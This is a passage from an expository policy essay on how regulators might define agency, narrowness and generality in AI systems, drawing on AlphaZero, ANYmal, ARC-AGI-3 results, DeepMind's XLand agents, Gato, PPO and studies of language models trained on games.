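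Factors other than horizon matter too. A contributor to the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a dangerous agent is more likely if training rewards only outcomes, if the system acts and observes in a tight loop, and if more of the world lies between the system and the outcome. By these criteria, a system trained on a company's share price over several years would be among the most likely to become dangerous. AlphaZero's training depends entirely on outcomes, but only a board lies between its moves and the result. ANYmal has a very tight loop but a horizon of seconds.

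Osogami would measure autonomy by the number of actions an agent takes in a row. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T without supervision. Counting actions alone would restrict robots more than language-model agents, because ANYmal's policy takes 180,000 actions in an hour, while a language-model agent could work all night using a few hundred commands. Osogami also allows sequences that closely resemble ones known to be safe. That would probably let the robot keep walking, but the regulator would then have to judge the task as well as count the actions.

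### Degrees of agency

Much recent work treats agency as a matter of degree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper whose contributors include the philosopher Peter Railton, reviews different kinds and levels of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators measure and limit agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

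Bengio and colleagues describe three components of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer arbitrarily gives one class twice the weight of another. A protein predictor trained only to match the data would therefore lack goal-directedness. A language model trained only to predict human text also lacks it, but usually gains it through later training, and a user can also supply a goal in the prompt.

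AlphaZero and ANYmal's policy have all three components to some extent. The thermostat does too, if a fixed rule for one switch counts as minimal intelligence. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so a developer can reduce the risk by restricting any one of them. Training a system for one task restricts its intelligence, and they describe self-driving cars as narrow agents of this kind.

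Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system has to balance and order. Generality rises with the range of tasks it can do. The systems they score include AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

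| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two language models are several generations old, and newer ones would score higher on some scales. AlphaZero would score much as AlphaGo does, since each of its networks plays one game. On the same definitions, ANYmal's policy would get about 1 for autonomy, because it automates a single task under an operator's commands. It would get 1 or 2 for goal complexity and 3 for efficacy, the lowest efficacy score for any system that can act directly on the physical world. A thermostat would also get 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and higher than AlphaGo. The protein predictor's efficacy would be about 2, because it can influence the world only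 through the people who use its output. It has no goal, so it wouldn't count as an agent.

Generality is the only one of the four scales that puts both narrow systems below both language models. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Waymo car scores at least as high as Claude on the other three scales. A regulator who ranked systems by those three would restrict the car more tightly than Claude. The other definitions don't reliably exclude narrow systems either, since the textbook sense covers both AlphaZero and ANYmal, the causal sense covers the training of both, and Cohen and his co-authors' wording arguably covers AlphaZero. A ban on agents that is meant to exempt these systems therefore needs a second test based on how many kinds of task a system can do or quickly learn.

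## What makes a system narrow

AlphaZero used a general learning algorithm to train a separate, narrow network for each game. A law that exempts "narrow" systems therefore has to specify whether the word applies to the algorithm or the trained network, and somebody has to be able to measure narrowness.

### Four things the word can describe

An environment is narrow if little can happen in it. A chessboard has 64 squares and fixed rules, and it contains no files, customers or money. A web browser, by contrast, gives access to nearly everything people do online.

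A system's inputs and outputs can be narrow even when its environment is broad. The four-legged robot ANYmal walks in the physical world, but its policy outputs only joint angles, so no amount of training would enable it to write an email. Text is a much broader output, since a line of text can be a chess move, a legal argument or a command that wipes a disk.

Competence is the range of tasks that a trained policy does well. When people call an AI "narrow", they usually mean that this range is small, and this kind of narrowness matters most for danger. Narrow inputs and outputs limit competence, but broad ones don't guarantee broad competence. For example, a speech-transcription model outputs text but may do nothing well except transcribe speech.

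Finally, the learning method can be narrow or general, and in reinforcement learning it is nearly always general. For example, ANYmal's policy and ChatGPT were trained with the same update rule. A law that restricted general methods would therefore cover almost all of reinforcement learning.

A project can be narrow in one respect and broad in others. For example, if a large language model is trained further on chess alone, its training environment is narrow, but its inputs and outputs are broad, and its competence probably is too. Inspectors can examine the environment, inputs and outputs before training starts, but they can only test competence afterwards.

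Whether a system is narrow also depends on what it could quickly learn, and that depends on whether "the system" includes the equipment that trained it. AlphaZero's finished chess network will never learn Go. But if AlphaZero also includes its training program and a few thousand chips, DeepMind's engineers could use it to train a superhuman Go player from scratch within days.

### Attempts to measure generality

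The most ambitious measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They take "wide" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ (mu). K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

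Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, but its score is very low because chess is one fairly complex environment in an infinite sum and it gets little reward in the others. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, scores higher because it picks up simple patterns in almost every environment. AlphaZero's chess network would do about as badly as Deep Blue. Its learning algorithm would do better, but it needs the rules of a new game in advance, and agents aren't given rules for the environments in the sum.

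Nobody could use this formula in a licensing decision. No program can compute K exactly. Its value also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer for which the descriptions are written. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the intelligence score therefore depends on the reference machine too. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is guaranteed that score only if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are above 100 bits. Chess, walking and office work are presumably far above that line, so the measure is least sensitive to the skills a regulator would care about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*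 (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, with no credit for skill alone. AlphaZero looks much less impressive on this measure. It needed 44 million games to master chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. After training, the frozen network acquires no further skills.

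*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a simpler scheme. It grades performance from "emerging" up to "superhuman" and classes systems as either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaZero is superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was emerging and general. The scheme is a useful reminder that neither property implies the other. But it can't rank systems that fall between narrow and general, and because it leaves out physical tasks, it has no clear place for a robot that can do any household job.

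### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. If an agent has a failure rate of δ (delta) up to depth n, its chance of success on every goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

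A world model here means a set of estimates, one for each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.033 at depth 501. The bound tightens as goal depth grows for any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model if it still succeeds at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

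The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. They ask the robot to push it 100 times and get either at most 30 openings or more than 30, and the robot has to commit to one of these goals with its first move. A competent robot picks the more likely one. The person then repeats the request with 31, 32 and so on. The number at which the robot switches goals, divided by 100, is approximately the probability that a push opens the door. The robot's choices therefore contain this information, even if it has no separate component that anyone would call a model.

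The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and rules that don't change. The agent must see the whole state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. Chess meets the last condition only if a new game can follow the old one, since captured pieces don't come back. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and it proves that less general agents already contain enough information to build a model. The competence assumption may be stricter than necessary. In Richens and colleagues' experiment in an artificial world with 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

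The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents. At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent only has to reach its goal with its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. ANYmal's policy is close to this case. It accepts many commands for speed and direction, but each concerns only the next few moments.

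The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal, because the proof depends on comparing the agent's choices under different goals. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, so the theorem doesn't imply that its network contains a model. The network may still have learned a good deal about how chess positions develop, and AlphaZero's search uses the rules that DeepMind supplied.

A world model matters for safety because it isn't tied to the goals that produced it. A planner with an accurate model of an environment can work out how to achieve any well-defined goal there, including goals the system was never trained to pursue. A policy that could reach any chess position on request would be general in this sense, but only within chess. Richens and colleagues call success on new goals "task generalization" and success in new environments "domain generalization", and they show that domain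 generalization requires strictly more knowledge. A ban on general agents mainly targets systems that can do both.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests domain generalisation with small, unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which are private. Each is a series of puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

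Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person may therefore not be able to solve all the games, although the foundation says that humans can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score on the level is the baseline divided by the system's own number of actions, squared, so a system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

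Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March 2026, at 0.5 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 per cent. In one run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. By late November, ARC Prize's results page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.

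These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra got 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent at best when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this stricter set-up with 81.2 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when OpenAI changed two settings (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Any legal test of generality would have to specify the set-up as well as the model.

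It would also have to exclude special preparation. In a trial before the launch, researchers built supporting software around three of the public games. With one such package, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but on a different one it scored 0 with or without the software. Responding to OpenAI's result, Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). *Tycho* (2026) describes a system that uses software made for the benchmark, and acknowledges that its tools have assumptions about ARC-AGI-3 built in.

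A system can also learn without changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open-weight language model that ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The model tested guesses about each game's rules and saved its findings in files, and Frieder trained no weights on the test games. This too is software made for the benchmark. Still, it means that a regulator can't assume a system has stopped acquiring skills just because its weights are frozen, although that assumption is safe for AlphaZero's network.

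ARC-AGI-3 separates the narrowest systems from the most general ones well. AlphaZero couldn't take the test, because its network accepts only board positions and its search needs the rules. However, a low score is poor evidence that a system is narrow. A regulator who had used the benchmark in March 2026 would have put Claude Opus 4.6, which could write software and hold a conversation on almost any subject, in the same class as a chess engine. A high score is also limited evidence that a system is general. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra as human-level general intelligence. The score also doesn't account for the computation behind each action. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 to $18 for a human volunteer.

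### Fifty Atari games

Suppose a company trains one policy to play fifty games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The policy sees the screen and moves a joystick. The number of games is by itself a poor measure of the policy's range, because many Atari games are variations on dodging and shooting. The ARC Prize Foundation's novelty test would probably reject a lot of them as near-duplicates.

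Testing the policy on a fifty-first game would be more informative. If it starts out playing no better than chance and takes as long to learn the game as an untrained network would, it has learned fifty separate, narrow skills. If it plays well within minutes, it has learned something about games in general, and its range is wider than the fifty games it trained on. Even then, its inputs and outputs limit it to tasks that someone can show on a screen and control with a joystick. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies little about this policy, because the policy has only one goal in each game, a high score. The theorem would apply more readily to a policy that could reach any screen a user asked for.

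### A simulator for any office task

Now suppose the company builds a simulator that can imitate any office job done at a computer, with working email, spreadsheets and accounting software. It would be hard to build a broader environment, but like the physics engine MuJoCo, the simulator contains no policy. If an engineer uses it to train a small network from random weights to copy totals from one type of invoice into one type of form, the result is a narrow system. Training a language model in it on ten thousand different jobs would probably produce the kind of general agent that a tool-only regime would forbid.

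A simulator's breadth limits what a policy can practise there, and the engineer's choice of tasks determines how much of that range it does practise. A regulator would need a list of those tasks, which is harder to check than the name of the software. Inputs and outputs are a weaker guide to how narrow a policy is when it operates a computer than when it operates a joystick. A policy that reads a screen and controls a mouse and keyboard has the same access to a real office computer as to a simulated one, even if it was trained only on invoices.

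### A text adventure played in a terminal

In a text adventure, a player explores an imaginary world by typing commands such as "open door" and reading the replies. Suppose a developer writes one in which the rooms are folders, the scrolls are files and the spells are programs. Typing "look" lists a folder's contents, and casting a spell runs a program. The replies match those of a real computer terminal, apart from the names.

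A policy that masters this game has learned to operate a computer. To see why, let f translate each state of the game into a state of the terminal, and let g translate each command, so that every state and command has exactly one counterpart. The two environments are the same in all but name if their rewards match and

P_game(s′ | s, a) = P_terminal(f(s′) | f(s), g(a))

for every state s, command a and next state s′. Any policy that wins the game with a certain probability will then complete the corresponding terminal task with the same probability, once a short program translates between the two vocabularies. An exemption for games would permit the training, and the developer could add the translation program afterwards.

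Legg and Hutter remark that seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test fits the format of observations, actions and rewards. A company could present bookkeeping or bank fraud as a game by describing the states, listing the moves and awarding points. The word "game" describes a format, so restricting a system to games doesn't by itself limit its skills.

The ordinary meaning of "game" doesn't settle what an exemption should cover. People can tell that chess is a game and payroll isn't, and courts routinely apply vaguer words. But ordinary usage is only reliable for existing games while nobody has a reason to stretch the word, and an exemption would give developers one. It also already includes "capture the flag" contests, which people play for fun and win by breaking into computers that the organisers have set up for the purpose.

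Format matters in practice, because real networks often fail when a familiar problem looks different. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.4 per cent on the official benchmark. The comparison is loose, because the official games are harder than the public ones and the rewriting lost some of the spatial logic. But it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the coloured grids. A policy trained on a text adventure might likewise fail in a real terminal unless someone translated between the two formats.

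This makes accidental transfer less likely, but it does little to stop a developer who wants the skill to transfer, because writing the translation is easy compared with training the policy.

The text adventure teaches real skills because its rules copy those of a computer. The rules of chess don't describe computer files or passwords, so a network that starts from random weights and sees only chess positions has no way to learn about either. A law could therefore exempt such networks by naming chess, because a developer can't rewrite the rules of chess to resemble something else. It couldn't safely exempt all "games", because the developer of a new game chooses its rules.

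## What a network trained from scratch carries out of its game

Training a network only on chess could still contribute to a general agent. An engineer could reuse the trained weights, train another model on recordings of the network's games, or apply the learning method outside games. A rule that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

### Weights: the next level of the same game

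In the late 2010s, researchers found that policies trained from scratch often failed on a new level of a game they had just mastered. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. The player starts at the left of the screen and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train a policy on some levels and test it on others of exactly the same kind. These are the results for the larger of the two networks they tested across the full range:

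| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The smaller network did worse, solving 97.9 per cent of the 500 levels it trained on but only 70.5 per cent of new ones. In a maze game, the gap closed only after about 128,000 training mazes. A policy can also score well on new levels without having learned the intended goal, and CoinRun later became a standard example of this problem.

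The same group followed up with Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and trained a separate policy for each. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that policies needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. The group also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, roughly as Atari games present them. Most became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then presented levels in random order, they found that the policies had mostly memorised a route and had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

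These results are old, and they don't show that policies trained from scratch can never generalise. The gap shrank when training included more levels, and larger networks generalised better. But even the best policies generalised only to other levels of the same game.

### Weights: one world with billions of tasks

DeepMind used XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects, to test how much a policy could gain from varied training. Each task combines a layout, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near a purple cube or holding a yellow sphere. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight. The policy receives a camera image, its goal and a reading from whatever it is holding.

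In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 layouts. The training software kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current policy.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the final agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks, none of which it had seen before. The rest were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, because a single moment of reward was enough. A harder comparison used a selection of hand-designed tasks. Without further training, the agent earned 39 per cent of an upper limit on the possible reward. After 30 minutes of practice on each task, it earned 77 per cent, while a network that started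 from random weights and had the same practice earned 9 per cent and usually got nothing. The trained weights therefore carried something useful from one set of games to another.

The skills they carried over had clear limits. In one test, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm. It fell in and couldn't get out, probably because the training worlds never contained a place a player couldn't escape. In another test, it built one ramp but failed when it needed several. It also couldn't lure another player onto a particular floor, although it learned an easier version after 30 minutes of practice.

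A successor called AdA could learn new rules without any change to its weights. Its tasks often had hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. AdA got several attempts at each task, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained AdA on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, without recordings of human play or text from the internet (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose at least as steeply as those of human players, though the humans complained of lag.

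AdA failed a task that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped a lot on some tasks but couldn't make up for what was missing from its training. But a policy trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than an identical one trained on 200 million, so AdA's range might have kept growing if DeepMind had kept enlarging the world.

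These agents did well on new games with little or no practice, so they learned something general by the test suggested earlier for a policy trained on fifty Atari games. But the researchers tested them only in XLand, where the physics and the controls stay the same. The agents accept many different goals, so Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models fits them better than it fits AlphaZero. Any world model they contain is a model of XLand and would be of little use in an office.

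A limit on compute might not have covered this work. Stooke and colleagues trained each agent on eight of Google's third-generation AI chips at about 50,000 steps a second. At that rate, 200 billion steps take about 46 days. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for one agent. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone use 10²² FLOP without permission. The whole project trained populations of agents over five generations and may have used more than 10²² FLOP.

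### Recordings of play

An engineer who can't use a game policy's weights can still use recordings of what it did. DeepMind did this in 2022 with Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, hold a conversation, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) counts 604 tasks in Gato's training. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and arm movements into sequences in one format and trained Gato to continue them.

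Many of the recordings came from specialist policies that had learned by reinforcement learning. One of these policies played 255 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and puzzles, and Gato learned to imitate it. *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that Gato came close to expert performance on more than 200 of those tasks. Across all its tasks, Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450.

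Gato was usually worse than the specialists it imitated, and it needed further training before it could do an unfamiliar task. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it then mostly beat a network of the same design trained only on the new task, but lost to it in the Atari game *Boxing*. Gato's broad training therefore helped somewhat, but this is weak evidence about games in particular, since the training also included text, images and robot data.

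A rule against agentic training that covers only reward-based training wouldn't apply to Gato, which DeepMind trained by imitation. The rule would apply to the specialist agents Gato imitated, but a regulator might well exempt them as narrow. Both stages would then be legal, even though together they produce a broader system than any of the specialists. Testing the finished model would avoid this problem.

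Games also produce recordings of people playing them. General Intuition, an American start-up, trains AI agents on clips from Medal, a sister company whose software lets players save and share clips of their games. Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track to collect three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). The company reportedly turned down OpenAI's $500 million bid for the data (Dina, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, 2026). By September 2026, when investors valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion, it was starting to make its models available (Takahashi, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, 2026).

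The valuation shows only that investors expect skills from games to be useful elsewhere. In any case, restricting reinforcement learning in games wouldn't affect this source of data, because the players are human. Cohen and his co-authors' proposal to ban long-term planning agents might not either, since it exempts systems that purely imitate people.

### Methods

Learning methods move between domains much more easily than weights do. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the update rule that trained ANYmal's walking policy, is the clearest case. For each action in a batch of experience, let ρ (rho) be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the system had predicted. PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

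min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range. With ε (epsilon) at 0.2, the value used for Procgen, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not improve the training objective any further in that round. The action can be a button press, a joint angle or the next piece of a word, as long as the network assigns it a probability, because nothing in the formula refers to games or robots.

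John Schulman was the lead author on the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, and he co-wrote the CoinRun and Procgen papers. OpenAI used PPO to train a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019. That year, its researchers also used PPO to adjust the language model GPT-2 to human preferences, and in 2022 they used it for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

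The method for rewarding these language models also came from games and simulators. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots and asked which behaviour they preferred. The researchers trained a second network to predict these preferences and used its predictions as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. Training a chatbot this way mainly requires replacing the clips with pairs of written answers.

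In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a version of PPO without the second network that predicts reward. This version scores each answer against other answers to the same question and keeps PPO's clipping. DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025.

DeepMind also applied AlphaZero's search to mathematics in AlphaProof, which it presented in 2024. AlphaProof treats proving a statement as a game played in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is one step of the proof, and the program wins when Lean accepts the result. A network suggests steps, a search explores them, and the network trains on the successful proofs, much as AlphaZero's network trained on its games. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people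 had translated them into Lean. Unlike AlphaZero, it began with a pretrained language model.

Researchers could do all of this by reading the papers and adapting the code, without reusing a game-playing network. A ban on training chess programs now would do nothing about PPO or AlphaZero's search, which have been public for years. It might slow the discovery of new methods, because testing ideas in games takes little compute. A Procgen run, for example, takes about 24 hours on one graphics card. But researchers can also test new methods directly on small language models, so the delay might be short. The history of PPO is therefore a much better argument for overseeing research on general training methods, as Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' treaty attempts to do, than for restricting individual chess networks.

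### Is reward enough?

So far, the weights of policies trained from scratch have been of little use outside the worlds in which they trained. Some prominent researchers think this is because those worlds were too simple. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, conjectures that a sufficiently powerful learner maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment would develop perception, language, social skills and the rest of general intelligence. One of its examples is a squirrel whose only reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel's surroundings are complicated, so to do this well it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and deal with other squirrels.

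The broader idea that intelligence serves to maximise reward is hard to refute, because almost any competent behaviour maximises some reward. The conjecture about learning is more substantial and could turn out to be false. One objection is that it puts no limit on how long the learning would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to humans. AdA is a partial answer, since a policy that trains on enough tasks can learn new ones quickly, but its tasks were far simpler than those a squirrel faces.

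Other critics doubt that a reward can express everything people want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper also co-authored by Precup and Singh, proves that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number hides conflicts between goals, such as speed and safety. These objections matter a great deal to someone who wants a useful and safe system, but less to a regulator, because a system could become generally capable while maximising a reward that describes human wishes badly.

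The environment is probably the greatest obstacle. A policy is unlikely to learn a skill that never increases its reward, as AdA's failure with the tool suggests. In a simulator without people or books, a policy has no English to learn from and gets no reward for learning it. To produce general intelligence in a simulator, engineers would have to build a world that rewards it, and nobody knows how rich that world would need to be.

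Silver and Sutton rely less on simulators in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that future systems will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. The rewards would come from measurable results in the world, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate. One of their early examples is AlphaProof, which they say started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

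Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest ever seed round (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, backed it that month. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

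Ineffable calls the system it wants to build a "superlearner". Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe it as a system that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* predicts that, if the company succeeds, the system will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Both pages come from investors, who benefit from sounding confident, and the company's funding and staff don't show that its method works. Still, Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, so regulators shouldn't dismiss the attempt.

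A law that exempted every policy trained from random weights would exempt the superlearner, and so would a blanket exemption for simulators if Ineffable trained it in them. The European Commission's presumption that a model is general-purpose wouldn't apply to a superlearner that produced neither language nor images, so somebody would first have to show that it was significantly general. Limits on compute would cover it if the training run were large enough.

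These exemptions would probably do little harm if Silver and his co-authors are wrong. But if they are right, a company could legally train a general agent from scratch, and the regulator might find out only after the agent worked. An exemption for from-scratch training therefore also needs to limit the training environment. XLand would be a hard case because its designers can keep adding new kinds of task.

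## Language models trained on games

Unlike a chess network that starts from random weights, a language model has learned English, arithmetic and programming before its first game, so practice at the game might strengthen an ability that it also uses elsewhere. Since 2025, several research groups have trained small language models on games and then tested them in other subjects. The models usually improve, sometimes by ten percentage points or more. But training on mathematics tends to help about as much, and models that have already been trained thoroughly gain much less. There is very little evidence that games make a model better at long practical tasks, which is the ability that supporters of a tool-only regime would most want to limit.

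### Gains on reasoning tests

In these experiments, the model writes out its reasoning before each move, and when it succeeds, training makes both the reasoning and the move more likely. Training on games could therefore strengthen a habit, such as listing every option before choosing, that the model then also uses when answering mathematics problems.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, tested this with a method they call ViGaL. They took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with seven billion weights and the ability to read images, and trained it on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In the other game, the model sees two views of a 3D object and has to decide whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earns 1 point, and following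 the required format earns 0.1 more. Training used 36,000 samples of each game and six NVIDIA A100 chips.

Each sample is one question about one position in a game of Snake. A separate network, trained with PPO, played the games that supplied the positions, and the language model never had to finish a game. So this was hardly agentic training, and a rule that defined agentic training by sequences of actions might not cover it.

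The table gives percentage scores before and after training. The last column is for MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers trained on mathematics.

| Test | Original model | Trained on both games | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
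| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| General vision | 72.4 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

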